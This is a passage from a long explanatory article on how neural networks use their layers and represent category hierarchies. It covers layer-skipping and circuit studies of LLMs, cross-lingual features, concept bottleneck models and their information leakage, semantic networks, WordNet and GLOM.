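Skipping a layer in the first half of the model greatly changed what the later layers computed. Skipping one in the second half had a much smaller effect on later layers, although it affected the model's predictions just as strongly. So the late layers work largely independently of one another.

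In a second version of the experiment, the researchers isolated the effect on future tokens by skipping a layer only up to a certain position in the text and measuring what changed after it. If a late layer computed a result that was used again later, such as how many eggs are left in a word problem, skipping that layer should affect the tokens that follow. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect on them, except for a few layers near the top.

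The transformer's design partly explains this result. A layer's output can affect later positions only through attention in subsequent layers, so a late layer's output has few chances to do so, and the last layer's has none. But this would produce a gradual decline, and Csordás and colleagues found an abrupt one near the middle.

Csordás and colleagues also applied the logit lens, which sends the stream at an intermediate layer straight to the model's final output step, skipping the remaining layers. The top-ranked tokens began to match the model's final prediction at about the same point. They conclude that the second half of the model mainly refines the probabilities of the next token. This is what one would expect if the model did most of its interpretation in the first half and then selected a word.

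### Harder problems and deeper models

If layers build on one another, problems with more steps should draw on later layers, because each step depends on the one before. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on future tokens. If layers 1 to 3 have effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the score is (1 × 0.6) + (2 × 0.3) + (3 × 0.1) = 1.5, and stronger effects from layer 3 would raise it. They calculated the score for mathematics problems of varying difficulty and for questions requiring varying numbers of facts, with 20 examples at each level. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of facts.

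The score counts only effects on future tokens, so it would miss extra computation that a late layer does for the token the model is about to produce. The researchers partly covered this gap with a different test, in which they replaced the stream at one token with an uninformative average and checked how late in the network the replacement still changed the answer. In an arithmetic example, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the network, and there was no sign that the model handled later steps of the sum in later layers. The pattern was less clear for a question that required two facts.

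Csordás and colleagues then asked whether a deeper model computes anything that a shallower one doesn't. They trained linear maps from each layer of a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to each layer of one with 14 billion. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the larger model looks like a stretched version of the smaller one, much as the two versions of BERT did. If the larger model had used its extra layers for a new stage of computation, some of its layers would probably have had no good match. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and a linear map that fits most of a layer's activity could still miss a small but important new feature.

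There are exceptions to the overall pattern. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 used all its layers. Its early layers seemed to work independently, and it began to combine information across positions only around layer 40. Small transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more layers for deeper calculations, so the transformer design doesn't prevent a model from doing so. Among 132 models on a public leaderboard, deeper ones performed better even after accounting for their width, so extra layers are evidently useful, even if they aren't used for longer chains of reasoning.

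### Early guesses and late choices

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026; first circulated in October 2025) tracked how predictions change from layer to layer in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* They studied four older models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using a tuned lens, which applies a learned linear map to each layer's activations before the output step. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time at the output. About 80% of these early predictions had changed by the last layer. They call this pattern "guess, then refine".

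It is debatable whether the early layers make guesses. A tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, so when a layer contains little useful information, the lens does best by predicting a common token. Gupta and colleagues checked for a related bias by making common tokens count a thousand times less in the lens's training, and common tokens still dominated. They infer that the result reflects the information in the early layers. That seems right, but a layer with too little information to predict the next token may not contain a guess at all. It may still hold plenty of information about the words already in the text, as BERT's early layers did.

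Their evidence about the later layers is stronger because some of it comes from an intervention. When Pythia-6.9B answered multiple-choice questions, the valid options (A, B, C and D) reached the top ranks within roughly the first half of the network, and the later layers selected one of them. The researchers then took activations from a run in which the model had to label a sentence "positive" or "negative" and inserted them at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when they did this at an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it at a later one, where the activations already determined the kind of answer. In this task, the model fixes the general form of the answer before its specific content, whereas people often expect a hierarchy to go from specific to general.

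Gupta and colleagues also found that easier tokens settle in earlier layers. Words such as "the" first became the top-ranked prediction around layer 5, and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20. When Pythia-6.9B recalled a fact with a three-token answer, the first token emerged on average around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. The later tokens are easier to predict because the model already has the earlier ones, as with "City" after "New York".

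Gupta and colleagues describe this as depth use that depends on complexity. The apparent conflict with Csordás and colleagues comes from using "complexity" in two senses. Although both studies drew on the same collection of factual questions, Gupta and colleagues measured when a particular token becomes readable, while Csordás and colleagues measured which layers influence later text as a problem gains steps. An easy token can be readable by layer 5 even if the model runs the same fixed sequence of computations for every problem.

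### From Dallas to Austin

Work on individual prompts more directly challenges the claim that models don't combine intermediate results. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which correctly completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then found the capital of Texas, or it might have learned to associate Dallas with Austin.

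To look for the intermediate step, they trained a replacement model that approximates the original with 30 million features, few of which are active at a time. For a given prompt, they traced which features raised or lowered the activity of others, and grouped by hand the features with similar meanings. The graph had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" and another from "capital" to a group of features that promote the names of capitals. The two paths met at features that promote "Austin".

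The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph by intervening on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the features for naming a capital largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model produced words that weren't capitals. In the best test, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

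The swap is good evidence of composition, because changing the intermediate result changes the model's answer to match. The same graph also contains a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model uses a shortcut too. Researchers do not know how often models reason in steps like this. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from those successes.

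The Dallas circuit is compatible with the flat depth scores. The model has to compute "Texas" before "Austin", but both steps could fit within the first half of the network, so a two-step chain doesn't imply that problems with more steps use later layers. The circuit does conflict with the broader conclusion of Csordás and colleagues that models don't break a problem into subproblems, solve them and combine the solutions, because Claude 3.5 Haiku did so on at least one prompt. This doesn't show that Llama does the same, or that either model can extend the chain to five steps.

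Csordás and colleagues reply to this work that such circuits combine low-level operations into a higher-level one. They know of no evidence for a more flexible kind of composition, in which a model uses the same mechanism sometimes to produce an answer and sometimes as a step towards another. Lindsey and colleagues describe something close to it. Given the start of a line of code, "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the model correctly continued with 27. The features that add 4 and 5 promoted the answer "9", as they would for a plain sum, but also fed features that used 9 as an intermediate result in the multiplication. Lindsey and colleagues call their graph of this computation suggestive, so it is weaker evidence than the Texas swap.

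In the graphs from Claude 3.5 Haiku, tokens before the last one usually contribute only through early layers, while the last token draws on all the layers. The Llama results agree on this point, since skipping late layers had little effect on future tokens. Both findings are consistent with a model that collects information from the preceding text in its early layers and does the remaining computation at the last token, where it predicts the next one.

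### Features shared between languages

Translation directly tests abstraction because it changes almost every token but keeps the meaning. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the same request for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. All three graphs contained groups of features for smallness, opposites and largeness, along with separate features that tracked the language. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, though only 10 had enough influence to appear in all three simplified graphs.

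Interventions showed that the operation, the word it applies to, and the language of the answer can be changed separately. The researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language. Changing the early features that track the language changed only the language of the answer. The "synonym" swap required activating the features at six times their normal strength, which pushed the model well outside its usual range.

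Lindsey and colleagues examined where in the network such sharing occurs by recording which features were active on paragraphs and on their translations. For each layer, they calculated the intersection over union of the two sets of features, the measure of overlap that Network Dissection uses for image regions. They compared this with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages to avoid counting features that are active on everything.

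In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the overlap in features between languages was highest in the middle layers, while features near the beginning and end were highly specific to one language. The middle layers were therefore the most abstract with respect to language. Claude 3.5 Haiku also had more overlap than a smaller model, and the difference was largest between languages that don't share an alphabet. The shared features still connected more strongly to English output words than to the corresponding words in other languages.

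More recent work at Anthropic also points to the middle layers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. They measured the effect of internal activations on eventual outputs, averaged over many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). The reportable representations lie within a band of intermediate layers, according to *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), a commentary that compares the work with a theory of the human brain.

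That result concerns a different property from the overlap between translations, since a model could be ready to report either an abstract idea or a narrow detail, such as the spelling of a name. The result does suggest that content the model can report is present well before the layers that choose the next word.

### When extra layers help

If so much is in place by the middle, why does a model need many layers? *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) answers this for a simplified transformer. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. In the paper's task, each example pairs a vector x with a number y = θ·x + noise, where θ is a hidden vector that is fixed within each prompt. The model has to use the examples to predict y for a new x.

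The theory compares L layers, each of which can collect only d numbers from the examples, with a single layer that collects all dL numbers at once. Both obtain the same amount of information, but what a later layer collects can depend on what earlier layers found. Raj and Reddy show that depth helps only if those earlier findings would change what later layers collect.

If θ has a Gaussian distribution, the uncertainty that remains after a layer's measurement depends on the direction measured, not on the value obtained. The best set of measurements is therefore the same whatever the results are, and one layer can make all of them together.

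In their other case, θ comes from a tree. Each branching point has its own coordinate, and θ involves only the coordinates along one path from the root to a leaf. A tree with three levels of branching has seven branching points but only three on any path. Suppose each of three layers collects one number. The first can measure the root's coordinate, which indicates the branch to follow, and the second and third can measure the next coordinates along the path. A single layer that collects three numbers takes all its measurements at once, so the result of one can't determine what the others measure. Raj and Reddy report that simplified transformers, once trained, matched the predictions, and that interventions on intermediate layers confirmed that earlier measurements control what later layers measure.

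In the tree example, the first layer narrows θ down to a large branch, and later layers narrow it to a single leaf. Depth is useful because the data are hierarchical, but the later layers hold more specific information. The example therefore supports the value of sequential processing, but not the idea that later layers are more abstract.

Skipping one layer in the second half of Llama had little effect on what the others added, so those layers gain little from running one after another, at least by Raj and Reddy's criterion. The comparison is loose because their model summarises a set of numerical examples rather than choosing words from a vocabulary.

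### Transformers trained on grammars

Nobody can say exactly how many levels of structure a model should find in natural text. In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) avoided this problem by training small transformers on an artificial grammar, the version of the Random Hierarchy Model in which parts vary in length. The grammar has three levels of rules and eight symbols per level. Each hidden symbol can produce two pairs or sixteen triples of symbols at the level below, so a sentence has between 8 and 27 tokens. The transformers had to predict the last token from all the others and received no information about the hidden symbols.

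As in the classification task with this grammar, neighbouring tokens can be grouped in more than one way, since the last three may form a triple or end in a pair. The inside-outside algorithm, a standard procedure from computational linguistics, resolves this ambiguity in two passes. The inside pass works upwards from the tokens and calculates how probable each stretch of text is under each hidden symbol. The outside pass works back down to the missing token, using the rest of the sentence to discard readings that don't fit.

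Parley tested the networks on 27-token sentences made entirely of triples, which were only about 1 in 8,000 of the training sentences, and used probes to detect particular hidden symbols at each layer. The highest-level symbol probed, which stands for the first nine tokens, became readable around the middle of the network and stayed readable afterwards. This happened in networks with 6 and with 12 layers, so its position depended on relative depth, as in BERT and the Qwen models. Other probes predicted the missing token, and their predictions kept improving through the second half of the network, after the high-level symbol had become readable.

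Parley interprets the first half of the network as the inside pass of the inside-outside algorithm and the second half as the outside pass. The probes support this order, but they don't show that the network performs the algorithm's calculations. No experiment tested whether changing a hidden symbol in the middle of the network would change the predicted token. "Most abstract" here means highest in the grammar, the largest whole built from parts. These experiments also trained the network to predict only the last token, while an ordinary language model predicts every token in turn.

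The levels also appeared one after another during training. Early on, the networks used only the last few tokens, and only the first few layers contributed. The triple rules allow about two of the eight symbols as a third token, and the pair rules also allow about two. A network that can't tell the two cases apart is left with the equivalent of about 3.4 equally likely options. Once it can recognise a genuine triple, the number falls to 2. Further training made higher hidden symbols readable and improved the prediction again. The classifiers trained by Cagnetta and colleagues, in contrast, learned all the levels with about the same number of examples. But the tasks differ, because a class label depends on the top of the tree, while a missing token can be partly predicted from its neighbours.

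Three-layer networks never reached the best possible score on the varied sentences, even with long training. Six-layer networks trained better and more reliably, and twelve-layer networks had practically the same learning curves as six-layer ones.

Parley also trained transformers only on sentences made of triples, where every part has a fixed place. A three-layer network was enough for these sentences. After its first layer, a probe could predict the missing token as well as the lowest level of rules allows, after the second as well as two levels allow, and after the third as well as all three allow. The order of the layers followed the levels of the grammar right up to the output, as the simple argument predicts. The networks with the other arrangement were deeper, so the comparison is not perfectly matched, but both kinds had the same basic design and learned the same triple rules. The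 main difference was that the deeper networks also had to resolve ambiguity.

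## Category hierarchies written down by people

Parley could look for particular hidden symbols in a transformer because the grammar behind the sentences was known in advance. Everyday categories have no such grammar, but people have spent decades writing down hierarchies of them. Researchers use these hierarchies to score what neural networks learn, and some build them into the networks, so an arbitrary choice in a hierarchy can affect both the scores and the networks.

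### Facts that owls inherit and penguins don't

In a semantic network, each concept is a node, and labelled links connect the nodes. Ross Quillian developed the idea in the 1960s as a memory for computer programs. It saves space by storing each fact once, at the most general node to which it applies. Suppose a network contains these facts:

- An owl is a bird, a penguin is a bird, and a bird is an animal.
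- Animals have skin.
- Birds fly.

A program can use inheritance to answer "Do owls fly?" It looks at the owl node, finds nothing about flying, follows the is-a link to "bird", and finds the answer there. To answer "Do owls have skin?", it follows one more link.

In *Retrieval Time from Semantic Memory* (1969), Allan Collins and Ross Quillian tested whether human memory also stores facts in a hierarchy, where each category inherits the properties of those above it. People took longer to confirm that a canary can fly than that it can sing, and longer still to confirm that it has skin. Each extra link in the hierarchy seemed to add about 75 milliseconds. Later experiments undermined this explanation. People are quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird than that a penguin is a bird, although both are one link away. They are also quicker to confirm that a dog is an animal than that it is a mammal,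 although "mammal" should be closer. These results make inheritance a doubtful model of how people store what they know, though it is still a good way to organise a knowledge base.

A program that applies facts about birds to every species in the category will conclude that penguins fly. The usual repair is to store "penguins don't fly" at the penguin node and have the program use the fact stored closest to the node in question. This takes little storage. In a knowledge base with 10,000 species of bird, 60 of them flightless, one general fact and 60 exceptions replace 10,000 separate entries.

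But the exception makes every inherited fact less certain. Before, "Pip is a bird" guaranteed that Pip flies. Now the program can only presume that Pip flies, and has to withdraw the conclusion if it is told that Pip is a penguin. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic, because adding a fact can remove a conclusion. The rule of using the nearest fact also fails when a node inherits conflicting facts from two parents. In the textbook case, Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican, Quakers are pacifists, and Republicans are not. Both facts are one link away, so distance doesn't determine which one to use.

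### The meanings of "is a"

Ronald Brachman argued in *What IS-A Is and Isn't* (1983) that designers of semantic networks were using one link, "is-a", for many different relations. "An owl is a bird" relates two categories, and can mean that all owls are birds, that being a bird is part of the definition of an owl, or that owls are typically like birds. "Archimedes is an owl" places an individual in a category. A program that treats all of these links alike can wrongly infer from "Archimedes is an owl" and "the owl is a popular emblem" that Archimedes is a popular emblem. Brachman recommended splitting the is-a link into its components.

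In a 1985 article, he added that a network can't define anything if every inherited property can be cancelled. If a triangle normally has three sides but exceptions are allowed, nothing rules out a triangle with four.

Description logics, a family of formal languages for knowledge bases, avoid this problem by giving the link one strict meaning, called subsumption. Category C falls under category D, written C ⊑ D, if every possible instance of C is an instance of D. Even if the only birds in a zoo are owls, "bird" doesn't fall under "owl", because there could be other birds.

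With strict definitions, a program can find links that nobody entered. Suppose someone defines a predatory bird as a bird that eats other animals, and also states that owls are birds that eat other animals. The program can then infer that "owl" falls under "predatory bird".

If "birds fly" strictly means that all birds fly, and penguins are birds that don't fly, then there can't be any penguins, and adding one to the knowledge base makes it contradictory. The author has to delete "birds fly" or move it to a new category, "flying bird", and place owls under that. The author then has to decide where each new species belongs. Treating "birds fly" as a presumption keeps the hierarchy simpler, but conclusions drawn from it are no longer certain.

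Strict is-a links are transitive, so if owls are birds and birds are animals, owls are animals. A knowledge base therefore needs to store only the direct links. *Learning Representations For Images With Hierarchical Labels* (2020) relies on this when it trains a model on a tree of categories. It always includes the direct links in the training data, because the model could not recover them from the other links, and it tests the model only on links that follow from the direct ones.

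Part-of links are not always transitive. A wing is part of an owl, and an owl is part of a breeding pair, but it is odd to say that the wing is part of the pair. Morton Winston, Roger Chaffin and Douglas Herrmann explained such failures in 1987 by distinguishing several kinds of part. The wing is a component of the owl, while the owl is a member of the pair, and transitivity can fail when a chain of links mixes the two kinds.

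Facts don't pass along part-of links the way they do along is-a links. For example, the fact that owls hoot doesn't apply to their wings. People who build medical knowledge bases have to treat part-of links carefully, because an injury to a finger is an injury to the hand, but amputating a finger is not amputating the hand.

### WordNet and ImageNet as answer keys

WordNet, a database of English that the psychologist George Miller began at Princeton in the 1980s, is the hierarchy that AI researchers use most. It groups words with the same meaning, such as "car" and "automobile", into sets and connects the noun sets by is-a links. It keeps part-of links separate and divides them into components, members and substances, much as Winston and colleagues recommended.

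ImageNet, which Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues introduced in 2009, attaches photographs to WordNet's nouns. Most vision networks train on 1,000 ImageNet classes, chosen so that none is a parent of another.

Researchers who look for a category tree in a model's activations usually check it against WordNet. Others use WordNet to grade errors. In *Interpretable part-whole hierarchies and conceptual-semantic relationships in neural networks*, Garau, Bisagno and colleagues (2022) describe the severity of a mistake as the distance in WordNet between the correct class and the network's answer. By this measure, calling an owl a hawk is a mild error, since both are directly under "bird of prey", while calling it a teapot is a severe one.

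A score that counts links between categories in WordNet depends on choices its creators made for other purposes. WordNet isn't strictly a tree, because some nodes have several parents. "Dog" is under both "canine" and "domestic animal", so one route from "dog" to "animal" has seven links and the other has two. The long route follows zoology, through "carnivore", "placental" and "vertebrate", and few people think of these steps when they see a dog. Counting links also treats every step as equal, so categories appear farther apart where WordNet is divided more finely.

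The choice of classes adds another bias. The 1,000 classes include about 120 breeds of dog but only one owl, the great grey owl. A network trained on them learns to distinguish between terrier breeds but is never trained to distinguish a barn owl from a tawny owl. If its activations show a more detailed hierarchy for dogs than for owls, the class list may be the cause.

WordNet records what nouns mean, but a picture can't always show whether a noun applies. When Kaiyu Yang and colleagues reviewed 2,832 categories of people in ImageNet in 2020, they judged 1,593 to be potentially offensive. Of the rest, they judged only 158 suitable for labelling from a photograph.

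### The middle of the tree

People start learning a category tree from the middle rather than from the top or bottom. Eleanor Rosch and colleagues showed in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (1976) that one middle level, which they called the basic level, has a special status. People shown a picture of a terrier call it a dog, and they confirm that it is a dog faster than that it is an animal or a terrier.

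Rosch and colleagues explained this by how much we can infer about an object from its category at each level. People could list few properties that all furniture shares, many that all chairs share, and hardly any additional ones that all kitchen chairs share. Chairs also have similar outlines, and people use similar movements when interacting with them, which isn't true of furniture in general. The basic level is the most general level at which members of a category still have much in common.

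Which level is basic depends on the category and the person. Rosch and colleagues expected names such as "trout" and "maple" to be basic, but their American participants treated "fish", "tree" and "bird" as basic instead. Later studies found that people first identify unusual members of a category, such as penguins, by their specific names, and that bird experts identify a bird's species about as quickly as they identify it as a bird.

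A network would therefore be closer to people if it separated dogs from birds first, and only later grouped both as animals and told terriers from poodles, rather than learning or computing categories from the top of WordNet down or from the bottom up. The ImageNet classes don't encourage this order because they mix levels. A network trained on them has to label one photograph "teapot" and the next with a particular dog breed.

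### Networks that must use stated concepts

Researchers can require a network to use concepts that people chose, instead of comparing a finished network with a hierarchy. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) resized one layer to have one unit per concept, such as "black wing" or "hooked beak", and trained each unit to match human labels for its concept. The later part of the network receives only these units' outputs. The prediction is f(g(x)), where g turns the image x into concept scores and f turns the scores into an answer.

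A person can then correct a concept by hand and see the answer change. Suppose the "owl" score is twice the "hooked beak" unit plus the "round face" unit, and the "duck" score is twice the "flat beak" unit. If "hooked beak" is 0.3, "round face" is 0.9 and "flat beak" is 0.8, the owl scores 1.5 and the duck 1.6. Someone who looks at the photograph and sets "hooked beak" to 1 and "flat beak" to 0 raises the owl's score to 2.9 and lowers the duck's to 0.

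Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. Independent training trains f on the true concept labels. Sequential training trains g first, then trains f on g's scores. Joint training trains both at once, minimising the error on the answer plus the error on the concepts multiplied by a weight λ.

They tested the models on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts. The joint model identified 80.1% of the birds correctly and the independent one 76.0%, compared with 82.5% for an ordinary network of the same kind. On knee X-rays, which the models graded for arthritis using ten concepts such as bone spurs, the joint and sequential models made slightly smaller errors than the ordinary network. Requiring the network to base its predictions on human concepts therefore caused little loss of accuracy.

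Replacing the model's values for two of the ten concepts with a radiologist's reduced the typical error in the arthritis grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. The independent model gained the most from having all its concepts corrected, because its second part, f, had trained on true values. But when Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for the X-rays, so that concept accuracy hardly counted in training, corrections slightly increased the error. The units still had their concept labels, but f had learned to use their values as if they represented something else.

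Koh and colleagues point out that the bird results are optimistic. The corrections came from a table of labels that gave every bird of a species the same concepts, and the experiment assumed that experts never make mistakes.

### Concepts with sub-concepts

The 112 bird concepts form a flat list. If a person switches off "animal" in a model with a flat list, "dog" stays on. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) switches off every descendant of a concept along with it, so one correction can remove an entire branch of mistaken concepts.

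A hierarchy also reduces the labelling needed if the model can find the lower levels itself. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) starts from a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. The model computes one vector for "present" and one for "absent" and mixes them according to the concept's probability. For a concept with probability 0.8, the mixture is 0.8 times the "present" vector plus 0.2 times the "absent" vector.

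The Concept Splitting method collects the vectors for one concept, such as "contains vegetables", from all the training images in which the model detects it. A sparse autoencoder then learns a dictionary for these vectors. Each dictionary entry becomes a candidate sub-concept, and the images that activate it receive a new label. If an entry is active mainly on pictures of onions, a person can name it "contains onions". Applying the same procedure to the remaining images finds sub-concepts that occur only when there are no vegetables.

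Hill and colleagues then train a second network, a hierarchical concept embedding model, on both the original and the new labels. It computes each sub-concept's vector from its parent's vector. To get the parent's probability, the model averages two estimates. The first is the probability of the parent's most likely sub-concept, and the second is one minus the probability of the most likely sub-concept that requires the parent to be absent. If these two sub-concepts have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, the parent's probability is (0.8 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.75.

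When a person marks "contains onions" as present, the hierarchical model also marks "contains vegetables" as present. This rule and the one in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* both follow from subsumption. Every picture with onions is a picture with vegetables, so a picture without vegetables has no onions. But the hierarchical model also sets the other sub-concepts of "vegetables" to zero, even though a picture with onions can also contain carrots. Subsumption doesn't justify that step, which is right only for sub-concepts that exclude one another, such as the species of a single bird.

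To evaluate the sub-concepts on ImageNet, Hill and colleagues named them automatically and asked 20 people whether each was an example of its parent. The participants said yes in 60.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for random words. In another 7.3% of cases, they said the two were the same thing, which is not a parent–child link. People also judged that 54.8% of the images labelled with a sub-concept showed it, compared with 0.9% of random images. The method finds real sub-concepts, but it also produces many wrong names or labels.

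Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) extended the method to a third level in *Digging Deeper*. Multi-Level Concept Splitting uses a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 main entries, each with its own smaller dictionary of 512. An entry in a smaller dictionary can contribute only when its main entry is active, so "red apple" never appears without "apple". People supply only the top-level labels, such as "contains fruit".

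The table gives the share of correct answers that *Digging Deeper* reports for three tasks. The kitchens are computer-generated scenes in which the model has to identify the recipe from the ingredients.

| Model | Pairs of handwritten digits | Birds (CUB) | Kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94% | 80% | 63% |
| Concept bottleneck, one number per concept | 23% | 65% | 60% |
| Concept embedding, one vector per concept | 92% | 76% | 59% |
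| Hierarchical, two levels | 92% | 74% | 57% |
| Hierarchical, three levels | 92% | 73% | 58% |

The model with the extra levels scored at most three percentage points below the flat embedding model. The researchers could test the third level only on the kitchen images, because the other collections have no labels for it. Even there, only apples, potatoes and peppers came in several varieties. The researchers scored the discovered concepts by the chance that a random image with the concept ranks above a random image without it, where guessing gives 0.5. Sub-concepts averaged 0.80 and sub-sub-concepts 0.79. These averages don't measure how much of what the method finds is meaningful, because they cover only discoveries that matched a concept on a prepared list.

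The method needs only top-level labels, with none for the varieties of apple, but the network had other sources of information about the varieties. All the models received their input from CLIP, whose training captions probably mentioned red apples. The recipes also helped, because apple crumble required one variety and salad the others.

Correcting the discovered concepts by hand often improved accuracy, but some corrections had no effect and others made the answers worse, particularly in the kitchens. Hill and colleagues suspect errors or biases in the discovered labels. Corrections to the original top-level concepts worked as well as they did in the two-level model, so the problem lies in the discovered concepts, which nobody had labelled.

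### What else a labelled node carries

In the table, the model with one number per concept gets 23% on the handwritten digits and the model with one vector per concept gets 92%, although both trained on the same concept labels. Those labels leave out facts such as "the first digit is 5", so the vectors must carry information beyond their labels, a problem researchers call leakage. Concept Splitting depends on leakage, because it could not find "contains onions" in a vector that encoded only "contains vegetables".

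Even a single concept score can leak information about things other than its concept. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using images of handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. The correct label was always "no", so the concepts should be useless for any other task. But a second network, given only the two scores, could tell odd digits from even ones with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This is possible because the scores are probabilities that vary with how much a digit resembles a 4 or a 5. For "is a 4", a 9 might get 0.10 and a 0 might get 0.01. Both scores mean "not a 4", but the difference between them helps to identify the digit.

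Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would remove that difference. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the answer that the graded scores add to the yes-or-no values. But rounding doesn't prevent all leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together hold a good deal of information about the images.

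*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examined how much this affects the bird benchmark. The researchers trained classifiers on the concepts that annotators had marked for each photograph, without the photograph. The best classifier identified species with 37.5% accuracy, while reported accuracies for concept models are commonly over 70%. The annotations are noisy, so 37.5% is not a strict limit, but much of the difference probably comes from something other than the marked concepts.

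The labels are one source of the problem. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same concepts, but these match the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time, partly because a leg or tail is often out of sight. Models still match the species-wide labels about 95% of the time, which they can do only by recognising the species and reproducing its typical concepts. High concept accuracy here is therefore partly evidence that the units do not represent the concepts they are labelled with, although Koh and colleagues took it as a sign that they do.

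Saralajew and colleagues also restricted how much of the image each concept score could depend on. When each score could depend on most of the image, the scores were enough to identify 72% of the species. This fell to 43% with patches of 33 × 33 pixels and to 16% with patches of 9 × 9 pixels. Very small patches also made the concepts harder to detect, so reduced leakage doesn't explain all of the drop.

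Even the local scores often came from the wrong part of the bird. In the model with 33-pixel patches, scores for head concepts peaked near the head 80% of the time, but scores for body concepts peaked near the body only 18% of the time. A model can identify the species from the head, and the species determines all the labels. Training on the annotations of individual photographs raised the figure for the body to 46%.

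In a concept embedding model, blurring the relevant part of the bird lowered the concept's score by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.017 more than blurring a random area. Someone who corrects "curved beak" in such a model may in effect be giving it information about the species. This is an inference from what affects the scores, since Saralajew and colleagues did not test corrections.

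Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that removing all leakage would be a mistake because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If "scales" is missing from a list for classifying animals, a model that uses only the listed concepts can't reliably recognise reptiles. He considers leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds correctly when people correct its concepts. Training can encourage this by penalising wrong answers when all the concepts have their true values. He adds that when the list is incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its answers.

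This is a good reason to use leaky models as tools, since a doctor who corrects "bone spur" mainly needs the grade to change appropriately. It is a weaker reason to trust the labels as a description of what the model has learned, because a reader who sees "curved beak: 0.9" can't tell how much of the score concerns the beak. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage is useful, and ask only that researchers find out where the accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

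### Building in levels for parts

All these models either organise concepts by is-a links or just list them. In 2021, Geoffrey Hinton proposed GLOM, a design for part-of links that he presented as an idea and not a working system. Garau and colleagues implemented it in a program called the Agglomerator.

The Agglomerator divides an image into patches and gives each patch a column of vectors, one per level. For a patch on a dog's ear, the lowest vector should represent the ear, the next the head, and the top one the dog. The network updates the vectors several times. Each new vector is the average of four weighted contributions: its own previous value, a message from the level below, a message from the level above, and a mixture of the vectors at the same level in other columns. The last contribution makes the vectors of neighbouring patches more similar. At the lower levels, the patches within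 each part should end up with the same vector, and at the top level, all the patches of the dog should share one vector.

In this arrangement, the same levels can hold an ear, a head and a dog for one image, and a feather, a wing and an owl for the next. It therefore doesn't need a node for every possible object, whereas a tree in a knowledge base does.

The Agglomerator misclassified 41% of the images in CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The capsule network, an earlier kind of network with built-in parts, misclassified 82%. Two convolutional networks misclassified about 28%, though they had already been trained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the Agglomerator misclassified 11%.

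The evidence that the network's levels represent parts is mostly visual. Garau and colleagues show the vectors for a few images, including an aeroplane whose patches form several groups at the middle levels and just two, object and background, at the top. They did not compare the groups with outlines of parts drawn by people, as Zhou and colleagues did for single units, or test whether changing a part's vector changed the whole. They consider the mechanism that makes columns agree essential for the groups to form, but after a short training run on CIFAR-10, the error was 12.7% without it and 12.8% with it. If they are right, the network can classify the photographs about as well without the groups, and reserving a level for parts doesn't ensure that the classification depends on parts.

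## How category hierarchies appear in learned geometry

The Agglomerator's designers built levels into it. Other networks train without built-in levels or links from WordNet, yet the vectors they learn can still mirror a category tree. In the simplest case, the vector for "owl" lies closer to the vector for "duck" than to the vector for "oak". Some researchers also predict the exact angles between vectors that would encode facts such as "an owl is a bird".

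### Broad distinctions come first in training

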